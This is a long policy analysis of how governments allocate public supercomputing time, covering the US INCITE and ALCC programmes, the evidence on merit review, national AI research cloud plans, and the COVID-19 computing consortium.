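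Helland cited the committee's advice as a reason for the change. She also wanted a clearer distinction between INCITE and computing for the department's own missions, and clearer responsibility for the quality of the science. From then on, the directors of the two centres would run INCITE's reviews. ALCC would also serve urgent national needs, such as the storm-surge calculations that Army engineers had run on the department's machines after Hurricane Katrina. The department later used ALCC time for pandemic research.

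By 2010 the department had given INCITE 60% of the time, the lowest share the new policy allowed, with 30% going to ALCC and 10% to the centres' directors. INCITE's share had fallen from 80%, but few applicants can have felt the cut, because the machines were growing so quickly. The programme allocated 265 million processor hours in 2008 and more than 1.6 billion in 2010, according to the DOE Office of Science. With an 80% share, it would have had about 2.2 billion in 2010. A government that wants to reserve time for missions will probably meet least resistance if it does so just as a new machine arrives.

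The ceilings on the three programmes are still the same:

| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's discretionary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | Up to 60% | 10% to 30% | Up to 10% |
| Meant for | High-impact research that needs the largest machines | DOE's missions, national emergencies, new users | Trial runs, software preparation, the centre's own priorities |
| Who decides | Managers of the two centres, from panel rankings | DOE programme managers, after outside review | Managers of each centre |
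| Applications | Once a year | Once a year | At any time |

### What the reviewers judge

INCITE's reviewers assess the science's quality and likely impact, the method, the team, the computing plan and the size of the request. They give the most weight to potential impact. The DOE Office of Science's *INCITE Overview and Policies* (2024) states that applicants' citizenship doesn't affect the decision.

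The first question in the Department of Energy Office of Science's *Questions that Reviewers are expected to answer*, from ALCC's 2020 round, is how the project supports the mission. But the missions listed there include discoveries that "transform our understanding of nature", so a cosmologist could easily answer it. The description of the top score mentions an important question, a suitable method and a knowledgeable team, but not the mission. Most of the steering probably happens later, when the department's programme managers choose among the reviewed proposals using "agency/office priorities".

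In practice, open and themed competitions support many of the same subjects. The DOE Office of Science's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 75 high-impact projects* (2025) highlights ten of the awards for 2026. Two are for fusion, one for radiation-resistant alloys, one for AI models of materials, and three for proteins, HIV and drug design. At least seven of the ten would fit the subjects in Britain's themed calls, although INCITE reserved no time for those subjects. The office picked these examples for publicity, so the full list may look different. A themed call would mainly have excluded projects like the study of gas between galaxies, which won 470,000 node hours.

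### Does open allocation pay?

Demand for INCITE has risen quickly. Teams asked for 103.5 million node hours for 2024, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*, and for more than 141 million for 2026. But the time is free, so heavy demand is weak evidence that the results are valuable. In 2008 Berger's group complained that the evidence for INCITE's success was largely anecdotal. The group asked for a formal study of the program's impact in about five years, and the department agreed.

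The most detailed financial evidence comes from a different service. XSEDE, which operated from 2011 to 2022, was the front door to supercomputers paid for by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers in any discipline could apply, and they asked for several times the available time. XSEDE ran the reviews and provided training, security and expert help with software, while universities and other centres ran the machines under separate grants. Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, estimated its return on investment as:

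$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\text{market value of services delivered}}{\text{cost of delivering them}}$$

The services cost about $21 million a year. Stewart and colleagues valued them at $39 million on cautious assumptions and about $67 million on the assumptions they thought best, or 1.87 and 3.24 times the cost.

Where a similar service was sold commercially, the team multiplied the amount XSEDE delivered by the market price. For online training, the team used the price of an Excel course for its cautious estimate and the price of a course in running Linux systems for its higher one. Many of XSEDE's services had no commercial equivalent, so the team asked supercomputer centres to estimate how many extra staff they would have needed without XSEDE, and research groups to estimate how many more months their projects would have taken. It converted the answers into salaries or consultants' fees.

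The supercomputer centres' own estimates make up half of the cautious total. People who receive a free service have a reason to value it generously, especially if their answers might affect whether it continues. Even an honest estimate can be too high. A centre may correctly say that it would take two people to replace a service, but if it had to pay them, it might decide to do without, because the service is worth less to it than the cost of replacing it.

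Several of the researchers had led XSEDE, and they write that an earlier version of their analysis helped end talk at NSF of breaking it up. One of the largest items in the analysis also depended on their judgement. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, avoided buying about $75 million of hardware after improving its software with XSEDE's help. Leaders of LIGO and XSEDE, who were among the paper's authors, agreed to credit XSEDE with half of that saving. This adds about a quarter of a point to the cautious return of 1.87.

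Parts of the method guard against overstating the return. Researchers often said that they couldn't have finished their project without XSEDE's experts, and the team counted this as only 24 months of saved work. It also fixed its prices before calculating the totals. The cautious estimate of the return would fall to 1 only if the centres and researchers had overstated the help they received by a factor of more than two.

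The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the machine time and the scientific findings. It shows that NSF got its support services at a good price. A service that gave time only to fusion projects could have scored just as well if its trainers and consultants were equally good. Stewart and colleagues also cite a comparison in which papers from research that used XSEDE received more citations than similar papers from research that didn't. But the reviewers had picked strong teams, who would probably have earned more citations whatever computer they used.

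Research on medical grants tests reviewers' judgement more directly. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after they allowed for applicants' track records. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) looked only at the best-scoring projects in the same data and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly.

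Reviewers can apparently tell good proposals from weak ones, but they struggle to identify the best of the good ones. INCITE has to turn away many good proposals. If the same pattern holds for computing, using a mission to break ties among good proposals would sacrifice little scientific quality.

### Old hands and new ideas

Critics of merit review say that panels favour established groups and familiar methods. Experimental evidence supports the claim about methods. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl (2016) randomly assigned medical research proposals to expert evaluators, who gave lower scores to highly novel ideas. At INCITE, at least half of the panel members are senior people such as laboratory fellows and department heads.

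Established teams also do well at INCITE through renewals. In 2008 Berger's group found that the programme almost always renewed multi-year projects, including some that had achieved little in the previous year. The Office of Science now says it has declined some renewals, often for lack of progress. But it also says that a quarter to a third of new proposals have historically won computing time, whereas about half of all proposals won time for 2026. If the total includes renewals, as the early counts did, existing teams must still be winning far more often than new ones. There is a decent reason to favour renewals, since stopping a three-year simulation after one year can waste the hours already used.

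INCITE has responded by committing 10% of its computing time to researchers within ten years of their PhD who haven't led an INCITE project. It made 14 such awards for 2026. Newcomers can also use discretionary time to test their software and collect the performance data they need for a strong proposal.

ALCC has also brought in newcomers, even though it is the mission-linked programme. Lauzon (2014), in *Overview of the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)*, reported that 14 of its 18 winners in 2010 had never led a project in ALCC or INCITE. By 2013 the figure was 18 of 38. The proportion was bound to fall as earlier ALCC winners stopped counting as new. About 13% of ALCC's project leaders went on to win INCITE awards. A programme can therefore combine mission steering with openness to newcomers if it makes both goals.

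### The yearly wait

Merit review is also slow. A team that INCITE turned down in 2008 had to wait a year to reapply. The centres wanted two calls a year, but the programme's managers worried about the extra paperwork. The department compromised by staggering the INCITE and NERSC calls, so that unsuccessful teams could apply elsewhere sooner. Discretionary time, available all year, is better for small requests. None of this would be fast enough for emergencies, which is one reason the department gave ALCC the job of responding to them.

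### When job size steers

INCITE is open to every subject, but a project has to need a large part of a leadership machine. The normal award is between 500,000 and 2 million node hours, and INCITE suggests that teams asking for less than 20% of the average award apply to another programme unless they can make a strong case.

The size rule favours some subjects over others. Simulating turbulence or plasma can keep thousands of chips working on one problem, while a biologist may need thousands of small, separate calculations that would run just as well on cheaper machines. Berger's group warned that simple tests of how much faster a program runs on more processors put some applications at a disadvantage. So the rule steers compute towards certain subjects, even though no minister chose them.

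Defenders of a size rule argue that a leadership machine costs so much because of the fast connections between its processors, and that small independent jobs waste those connections. This is a good argument as long as a biologist with many small jobs can run them on another machine. If a country has only one large public machine, a size rule can shut out whole fields.

The rule also hasn't produced the concentration its designers wanted. In 2008 Berger's group thought 55 projects were too many for the support staff, and the department agreed. INCITE had 61 projects in 2013 and has 75 now. A merit competition that attracts many good proposals creates pressure to spread the time among them, which DSIT set out to resist by preferring "big bets".

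### Fusion against medicine

The hardest objection to answer is that a scientific panel can't weigh fusion against medicine. At INCITE, each panel ranks proposals in only one area of science, and an awards committee of the two centres' directors and other senior managers combines the rankings. These managers know which programs will run well on Frontier, but they have no special claim to decide how many hours a possible HIV treatment deserves compared with a fusion plant.

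Polanyi answered that no scientist understands all of science, but each can judge the work of neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements form chains that keep standards similar everywhere. A funder should then move resources between fields until the weakest project it supports in each is about equally good. This could work for plasma physics and astrophysics, which share equations and sometimes software. The chain from plasma physics to virology is much longer, and Berger's group found that reviewers in different disciplines worked so differently that their scores were hard to compare.

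Polanyi also judged research by its value to science and deliberately left out its practical benefits, which are what a minister wants to know about. Reviewers' expertise doesn't equip them to weigh those benefits against each other. Advocates of open competition can fairly reply that governments haven't weighed them well either, since the Genesis list gives no reasons for ranking one goal above another.

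If neither side can compare the fields reliably, it makes sense to limit how much depends on the comparison. The United States does this on Frontier and Aurora by dividing the hours into shares, so officials can misdirect at most 30% of them, however badly they choose their priorities for ALCC.

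## The case for backing research that companies neglect

Some academics and policy analysts want public compute to go first to research that would help many people but earn little money, such as safety research, independent checks of companies' claims, and science with no foreseeable commercial use. A panel that selects projects on merit can give public compute to excellent work that a company would have paid for, which is the waste they want to avoid.

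This is the market-failure argument that Mazzucato found too modest, applied to machine time. Suppose a study costs $c$, would earn the company that ran it $v$, and is worth $s$ to everyone together. The company skips it, and society loses out, whenever

$$v < c < s$$

A reliable way to detect deception in AI models might cost $1 million to develop, save its inventor $200,000 and be worth $5 million once every developer had copied it. Economists call such a method a public good because one developer's use doesn't limit another's, and nobody can stop others from using it once it is published.

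This argument supports reserving a share of a supercomputer only if three more things are true: a lack of compute is what holds the neglected work back, the reserved hours reach the people who would do that work, and those people would not have done it without them.

### Plans for a national research cloud

In March 2020 the leaders of 22 American universities asked the president and Congress for a "national research cloud". Ho, King and colleagues at Stanford set out the reasoning for it in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). They argued that the commercial success of old discoveries was hiding a shortage of new basic research. As computing grew more expensive, researchers left for companies, and their work shifted toward products. Public compute, combined with government data, would let universities study questions that might not produce benefits for decades. It would also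 let outsiders audit large models for bias and privacy violations.

Stanford had an interest in the outcome. It had lobbied for the law that set up a task force on the idea, and the institute that commissioned the work receives money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Ho and his co-authors disclosed this and wrote that donors had no part in the research.

The NAIRR Task Force, which planned what became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). It argued that unequal access to compute was skewing American AI research, and it named auditing, testing and safety among the areas that stood to gain. Dakota Cary, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had urged the task force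 in *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force* to back research regardless of its commercial prospects and to help people whom the market serves badly.

Both plans choose recipients mainly by who is applying. Ho and his co-authors would start with faculty eligible to lead research grants. Each would get a basic amount of compute without a competition and could apply for more if they needed it. They left companies out, partly because they expected firms to set up subsidiaries just to qualify. The task force would also admit non-profits and small firms with federal research grants. These rules use a person's employer as a rough guide to whether their work is neglected, but plenty of university research is on topics that companies already fund.

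Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a government might use compute to favour safer kinds of AI. It is hard to control who benefits from data and algorithms because they are easy to copy, whereas the owner of a computer can lock people out and measure exactly how much computing each user gets. But the co-authors disagreed about which of these policies they would want, and they warn that controlling compute can concentrate power.

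### What companies leave undone

Ho and his co-authors cite an estimate that 82% of the algorithms now in use came from non-profits and universities with government support. That is a reason to value public research, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those algorithms companies would have found on their own a few years later.

Their example from biology is more mixed. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A group led by University of Washington scientists then built an open competitor, and Ho and his co-authors suggest it may have done so partly out of fear of a private monopoly. But DeepMind also released AlphaFold to outside researchers, so a company had supplied a public good too.

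The argument is more convincing for independent checks. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images to text. Researchers at first credited its success to a particular training objective. About three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less of the credit. Khandelwal and his colleagues think academics are ideally placed to run such experiments, but the people who ran these worked at Google. Companies have a reason to check their rivals' technical claims, but much less reason to publish a test that makes the whole industry look dangerous.

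Companies now pay for some safety research themselves because it makes models more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make them safer. By 2022 OpenAI had used the technique to make a language model whose answers people preferred to those of a model a hundred times larger. The case for a public share therefore covers only part of safety research, mostly work that would slow a product down, embarrass its maker or help competitors equally.

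### Is compute what researchers lack?

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics. When asked what they would do first if their project's budget doubled, 52% said hire people and about a fifth said buy computing. For their most significant project, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important, while 52% rated large amounts of compute that highly. Academics reported using about as many GPU hours on their biggest projects as researchers in industry did.

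These results weaken the case for supporting neglected research with compute, but they probably understate how much a lack of compute limits research. The team drew its academic sample from people who had published in leading journals and conferences, so it would have missed researchers who couldn't publish there because they lacked compute. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have, and one respondent described deliberately choosing projects that didn't need much. Although 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

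Later surveys suggest a more serious shortage. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of the 229 language researchers who reported their hardware had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to 86% of all the GPUs reported. In April 2024 Khandelwal and his co-authors surveyed 50 academics, who could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. But the team recruited partly through social media, which may have attracted people who were already unhappy with their access to compute. Researchers who want more compute may also want another colleague more, and CSET's question about a doubled budget made its respondents choose.

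Skill can partly replace hardware. Khandelwal and his co-authors estimated that four GPUs of an older type would take 41 days to retrain Pythia-1B, a small open model, with standard settings, but 18 days with the best combination of settings. Four GPUs of the same generation as Isambard-AI's would take eight days, or 768 GPU hours. The smallest award in UKRI's 2026 call, 50,000 hours, would cover about 65 such runs, so even a small share of a national machine would support a careful series of experiments on small models, each changing one thing.

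### Models behind a paywall

Much safety research is about the most capable models, and GPU hours don't give researchers access to them. Their developers mostly sell access through an interface, which lets customers send questions and read the answers but not inspect or change the model's parameters.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs deeper access. An auditor who has the model's parameters can search for weaknesses far more efficiently, study what happens inside the model, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back. In the same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned that companies' terms of service deter independent testers, who risk losing their accounts. An award of computing time on Isambard-AI would not give researchers the parameters or protect their accounts.

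Public compute is more useful when the model has open weights, or when researchers have to train one from scratch to see how an unwanted behaviour develops. For closed models, a government may do more good by negotiating or paying for access. An American workshop in May 2024, described in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), treated models as a national resource for researchers, alongside compute and data.

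### Who would use the hours

When a funder reserves computing hours for safety, some applicants will relabel their existing work as safety research. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, note that academics whose promotion depends on funding may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they think most important. Relabelling doesn't require lying, because a project that helps a model follow instructions more accurately can be described as work on reliability or as product improvement.

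Reviewers may not be able to distinguish safety research from relabelled projects by test scores. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that models' scores on safety tests often rose with their general ability. A reviewer who rewarded progress on those tests would partly be rewarding ordinary improvements in AI. A narrower definition of safety would keep out more relabelled projects, but it might also leave too few applicants to fill the share.

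The researchers who apply for compute may not be those who have the least. Gelles and her co-authors found that researchers who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about getting enough. CSET warned that if these heavy users were also the keenest to claim it, providing compute on a large scale could widen the gap between them and other researchers. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 about three-quarters of the time on shared American research systems went to universities in the top research category, although these systems also served many smaller institutions.

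Some neglected work needs money more than compute. A reserved share of GPU hours won't help much with a lawyer's study of how police use facial recognition, for example. When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. One respondent wanted their taxes to fund decades of "investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware".

### Would it have happened anyway?

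The value of an hour, as set out for missions, was the worth of a goal multiplied by how much the hour raises the chance of reaching it. People who worry about neglect would add a term:

$$\text{value of one more hour} \approx (1 - q) \times W \times p'(h)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that somebody would have done the same work without the award. Suppose a fusion simulation and a safety test are otherwise equally valuable. If there is a 70% chance that a private fusion company would have run the simulation, and a 10% chance that anyone would have run the test, an hour of compute is worth three times as much on the test.

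Economists have estimated something close to $q$ for grants, though nobody observes it directly. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared researchers who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health with others who narrowly missed out. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many of those who missed out found money elsewhere.

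Academics who lose a bid for compute probably have fewer alternatives, since few of them have any cloud budget. They may still run a smaller version of the project without the award, in which case the award adds only the difference between the two versions. For an independent check on a company, $q$ depends on whether another outsider would have done the check, because the company cannot check itself independently however much it spends on testing.

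### The objection from AI Now

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which also wanted to reduce the power of large technology companies, sharply criticized the research cloud in a letter to the task force. They argued that the government would have to rent computing from those same companies, paying them in the name of making AI more democratic. They warned that researchers would come to depend on the companies' tools and that regulators would find it harder to act against the companies.

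The letter quotes John Etchemendy, co-director of the Stanford institute, who thought it would be "a huge mistake" for the government to build its own supercomputer centre because the equipment would soon be out of date. It also objects to the idea that important AI research is whatever needs the most computing. The two groups wanted the money to go to scholarships, to neglected fields that study AI's social effects, and to public consultation with the communities that AI harms.

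Ho and his co-authors had heard this worry before they published. People from both organisations had attended their workshop that August. They conceded that the research cloud would not "categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power" in the industry, and said that antitrust policy was a separate task. But they partly agreed with the critics on ownership, citing studies at several universities that found owning a busy machine much cheaper than renting one. At Virginia Tech, five years of computing cost about $15.5 million on the university's own system, compared with $136.3 million for the same work on reserved Amazon servers. They recommended renting at first, because it was quick, while building a public machine as a trial.

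The task force, whose members included a Google Cloud vice president, chose a mixture of computing from universities, federal laboratories and companies, coordinated by an organisation outside government. Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 letter, was still sceptical when NAIRR's pilot began, as she explained in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). The pilot relied partly on computing donated by companies, which costs taxpayers less than renting it, but a company can withdraw its donation if researchers use it for work critical of the company.

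Since then the design has moved further toward public institutions. According to Allen and Taufer, the National Science Foundation gave $35 million in September 2026 to a NAIRR Operations Center led by university supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas. That is less than the task force budgeted for one year of coordination.

The letter was too pessimistic in saying that no institution meaningfully separate from the big platforms could provide enough computing in the short or medium term. Isambard-AI has since shown that a government can build a large AI machine without renting it from a cloud company. The government still had to buy the chips from NVIDIA, so public researchers now depend on a different powerful supplier, though a chip maker has less say over their daily work than a cloud company would.

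### When safety is itself a mission

When a government names safety as a mission, people who want public compute to serve missions and people who want it to support neglected research may back the same award, such as Britain's reserved share for the AI Security Institute. They would disagree if AI companies began to fund and publish enough safety research. Those who had backed the award because safety was neglected would want to move the compute hours elsewhere, while advocates of missions could still argue that safety matters too much to drop.

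They would also disagree about several existing missions. Drug discovery and fusion both attract private investors, so a project in either field would have to show that those investors were ignoring it. A treatment for a disease that mainly affects poor countries might meet that test. The Sovereign AI Unit, which gives computing hours to British AI companies, would find it harder to justify its share.

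Naming safety as a mission also lets ministers decide what the word covers. A government that uses AI to detect benefit fraud may be reluctant to fund research into its mistakes, so independent checks need some distance from the government as well as companies. Ho and his co-authors were wary of letting officials judge the direction of research. For the basic allocation, they proposed reviewing ethical complaints only after the fact and withdrawing access only for serious violations. A basic allocation for every eligible academic would protect independence better than a themed call on safety, but many of its hours would go to research that was not neglected.

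## The pandemic as a test of emergency allocation

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hardly anyone disputed that governments should seek treatments and reliable forecasts quickly, and computing centres were willing to interrupt other work to help. If directing public compute to a goal works anywhere, it should have worked in 2020.

### Five days in March

The idea came from Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research and now the leader of the Genesis Mission. In March 2020 Gil called the White House science office, offered IBM's machines and asked whether the country could make better use of its supercomputers against the virus. Jake Taylor, the official who took on the job, describes in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* sketching a plan on a Wednesday night, with a launch due by Monday. A similar partnership in quantum computing had taken three years to build.

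President Trump announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March. According to the organisers' account, *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), the first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March.

The founders moved this fast partly because they didn't use contracts. Members agreed to a short statement of intent to offer computing and advice for free, at their own risk and without liability to one another. Route Fifty (2021) reported that Gil later said they had done it "without exchange of money or contracts".

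The founding members were IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, two universities, five energy department laboratories, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Their machines had a combined capacity of over 300 petaflops (a petaflops is a million billion operations a second). The consortium later grew to 43 members and over 600 petaflops. These figures are the full capacity of the members' machines, of which COVID researchers received only a part. Summit, at Oak Ridge, accounted for 200 petaflops and continued to run other users' work.

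Researchers applied to the consortium with a three-page proposal for work that could have an impact within six months, using the online system through which XSEDE already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Volunteer scientists judged each proposal's merit, and a committee of the machines' owners matched the successful ones to suitable computers. Signing up with the host centre then typically took a day or two. The wait was much shorter than INCITE's, which is more than seven months from the application deadline to the first jobs.

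Thomas Cheatham, a University of Utah professor, already had large awards of computing time when his team applied on a Sunday. The team had approval by Tuesday, and he said in Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that "the ready and immediate access" was what helped.

Most of the demand came early. Researchers had sent in 100 proposals by 9 May 2020 and 148 by 1 July, but only a little over 180 by October 2021. Reviewers had approved 78 of the first 148, about the same success rate as INCITE's for 2026, though the applicants were very different. According to its website, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium had 114 projects in all and stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022.

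### What Summit's other users gave up

Giving some users free hours on a busy machine usually means that other users get fewer. The clearest figures are for Summit, then the fastest supercomputer in the United States, and come from OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that ran it.

| Programme | Projects | Summit node hours, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 39 | 22,455,974 used |
| ALCC | 52 | 6,524,243 used |
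| Preparing software for Frontier | Not stated | 1,912,122 provided |
| COVID-19 consortium, out of ALCC's share | 21 | 2,328,000 awarded |

The consortium's hours came from ALCC, the mission-linked competition. They equal 36% of the hours ALCC used, 10% of those INCITE used and 7.5% of the total for the table's first three rows. Summit's 4,608 nodes could have supplied 40.5 million node hours that year if they had run nonstop. The COVID projects received less than 6% of that, or about 12 of Summit's 200 petaflops averaged over the year.

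INCITE seems to have lost little time. It was due 60% of the available time, and its 22.5 million node hours would be 60% if Summit was available for about 92% of the year, which is plausible. ALCC's 20% would then have been about 7.5 million. If the 6.5 million that ALCC used includes the COVID work, and the COVID teams spent everything they were offered, ALCC's other projects had only about 4.2 million. In that case, the emergency work mostly displaced other mission projects, while the winners of INCITE's open competition kept their time.

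But the figures can't confirm this, because they mix hours awarded with hours used, and many projects leave part of an award unspent. OLCF also doesn't say whether ALCC's total includes the consortium's hours. If the total excludes them, the consortium's share of the combined total falls from 36% to 26%. The department may have been holding some ALCC time for emergencies anyway, so that nobody lost an award. The totals also don't show delays, since a simulation that waits a month behind urgent work uses the same number of hours when it runs.

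The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges that the shift to pandemic research "delayed other S&E [science and engineering] projects", but it doesn't name the projects or count the computing hours. The hours would have been hard to count across the whole consortium because the organisers never had time to connect the members' machines to a shared accounting system.

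Paul Dabbar, then the energy department's under secretary for science, told Nextgov that electricity, cooling and other running costs were "relatively minor" compared with the cost of building the machines. That comparison leaves out the largest loss, the research that would otherwise have used the computing time.

Some members offered computing time that displaced fewer regular users. NASA always reserves part of its supercomputing for national priorities outside its own work, and it offered all of that share to COVID researchers. Japan had planned to open Fugaku, its new flagship machine, in 2021, but it made about a sixth of the machine available a year early, before Fugaku had a full set of regular users.

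### Europe's fast track

PRACE, a partnership of 26 European countries that allocated time on some of the continent's largest machines, set up its own emergency call for proposals. A small committee began work on 21 March 2020, the day before Trump's announcement. PRACE's ordinary calls take five months. For the emergency call, reviewers took a few days and the computing centres handled allocations in about a week, according to López, Del Debbio and colleagues (2021) in *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe*.

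The fast track awarded half a billion core hours (a core is one of the many processing units on a chip) for use over six months. An ordinary call awards 2.5 billion over a year, so López and colleagues calculate that the fast track, while it lasted, was equivalent to about 40% of one call. But PRACE held two ordinary calls a year, so two sets of projects were running at any time, and the emergency work was equivalent to about a fifth of the normal load. Some of the emergency projects ran on national machines, so even a fifth overstates what PRACE's regular users could have lost.

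The European reviewers were more selective than the American ones. By December 2020 they had considered 83 proposals and approved 30, according to HPCwire's *PRACE Boosts Support to COVID-19 Research* (2020). They tried to avoid duplicating work. Seventeen teams wanted to screen molecules for possible drugs, several of them with similar methods and molecules. The committee required that laboratories test the results, and it approved six of the seventeen. It also rejected "opportunistic science", meaning projects that used the pandemic as an easy way to get time on a large machine. López and colleagues concede that avoiding overlap can let the first proposal on a topic beat a better one that arrives later.

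PRACE's ordinary projects need at least 35 million core hours and software that runs well on about a thousand cores at once. The committee also waived these requirements for useful work that wasn't ready for a large machine, and sent some of it to smaller national machines.

### From a list of molecules to a patient

By the end of 2021, the American consortium's projects had produced just over 70 publications, datasets and other products. The organisers call the direct effect on the pandemic "mixed", and the results varied widely by type of work.

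Drug screening got the most attention. Its simplest form is docking, in which a program fits a candidate molecule into the three-dimensional structure of a viral protein in many positions and scores how tightly it binds. The program repeats this for thousands or even billions of molecules, and chemists test those with the best scores in the laboratory. López and colleagues warn that docking usually produces plenty of hits, because molecules are sticky, and that many of these hits have no medical use.

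Micholas Smith and Jeremy Smith ran an early screen on Summit in February 2020, before the consortium existed. They searched more than 8,000 compounds for any that might block the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, and published a list of 77. None became an approved treatment for COVID-19. Early screens often treated the spike as bare protein, although sugars cover much of it. López and colleagues explain that later screens had to include the sugars to find realistic drugs.

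On Fugaku, Yasushi Okuno's team used a more demanding method, simulating how atoms moved as each drug met an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. The team screened 2,128 existing drugs and announced several dozen candidates in July 2020. Two of the most promising were niclosamide and nitazoxanide, which doctors use against parasites. Neither did well in patients. Rocco and colleagues (2021) found that nitazoxanide lowered the amount of virus but did not clear up mild symptoms any sooner than a placebo over five days of treatment. Cairns and colleagues (2022) found that niclosamide did not clear the virus significantly faster. Researchers abroad were already testing several of Fugaku's candidates, so the simulations may have added little to what doctors would have tried anyway.

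Supercomputing led more directly to a trial of raloxifene, an osteoporosis drug. Exscalate4CoV, a European project, picked it out by computer, and Italian hospitals began giving it to patients in October 2020. The trial ended early with fewer than 70 people, too few to establish whether the drug helped.

Virtual screening can lead to a useful drug. The Japanese company Shionogi found the starting point for its antiviral ensitrelvir by screening its own library of compounds on a computer, and Japan gave the drug emergency approval in November 2022. But Shionogi also had chemists to test the hits and redesign the molecule, and money for trials, none of which an award of machine time provides. In another case, an extra trial was worth far more than an extra million node hours. The first drug shown to reduce COVID deaths was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. Britain's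 RECOVERY trial established the benefit in June 2020 by giving it to about 2,000 hospital patients chosen at random.

Work on the structure of the virus more often achieved its aims. López and colleagues report that simulations gave their best results on the spike's sugar coat, which experiments can't fully resolve. Rommie Amaro's group at the University of California, San Diego found in 2020 that two of the sugars also help hold the spike open so that it can attach to a cell, and laboratory tests supported this. The finding was useful for drug design but came too late for the first vaccines, since Moderna had begun its first human trial on 16 March, six days before the consortium's launch.

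Airflow studies had a shorter route to practical use. Engineers already had software that ran well on large machines, and their results could become advice about masks or ventilation without a clinical trial. A team led by Makoto Tsubokura used Fugaku to simulate how droplets spread in places such as offices and trains. In a 2022 paper on the work, Ando and colleagues report that the results reached the public through the media and became part of official policy. The team was describing its own influence, though, and Japan had been telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact since March 2020. The simulations probably made that advice more detailed and persuasive.

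Another airflow project was harder to put into practice. The American consortium supported simulations of a device that would let one ventilator serve several patients. That March, American medical societies had advised against sharing ventilators, so better airflow calculations could remove only one of the obstacles to using the device.

Epidemic forecasts could have influenced policy fastest, but most forecasters' software wasn't built for supercomputers. The basic models sort a population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and can run on a laptop. More detailed models follow individuals. Ozik and colleagues (2021) used Argonne's machines to simulate each of Chicago's 2.7 million residents and gave their results to city and state officials. Such models need reliable data on how people behave. López and colleagues found these data very hard to obtain, and more computing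 doesn't solve that problem.

### What the organisers would change

The organisers credit XSEDE's existing review system with much of their speed. For next time, they want permanent staff to run a similar system, and they say little about bigger computers. Slides that NSF published in 2022 also recommend having data, data-sharing agreements and working software in place before a crisis.

The organisers also wish they had involved the main federal health and emergency agencies earlier. Projects on patient care had the most direct path to saving lives but were among the least successful. The organisers blame restrictions on patient data, weak links to front-line medicine and medical teams' inexperience with supercomputers.

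Launching without contracts saved time, but it created another weakness. With no agreements on who would own a discovery, the consortium could support only work that its researchers would publish openly. The organisers think this kept out companies developing treatments, which were often best able to take a promising molecule further.

### The reserve that stayed on paper

Several members wanted a permanent successor. In December 2020 the White House science office asked for ideas and received seven responses. The National Science and Technology Council published a plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve in October 2021. One model for the plan was the merchant marine, whose civilian ships and crews can serve the military in wartime. Owners of computers would agree in advance to make them available in a crisis, a programme office would draw up rules for activating and deactivating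 the reserve, and everyone involved would rehearse at least once a year.

The plan estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software connecting the machines another $2 million. The largest cost was spare capacity, for which agencies would spend an extra 20% on computing each year. They would use the additional machines for ordinary research in normal times and hand over a much larger part of their systems in an emergency. For Summit, 20% would have been about 8 million node hours a year, more than three times what the consortium received. That looks generous for another pandemic alone, but the council was also planning for hurricanes, cyberattacks and damaged infrastructure.

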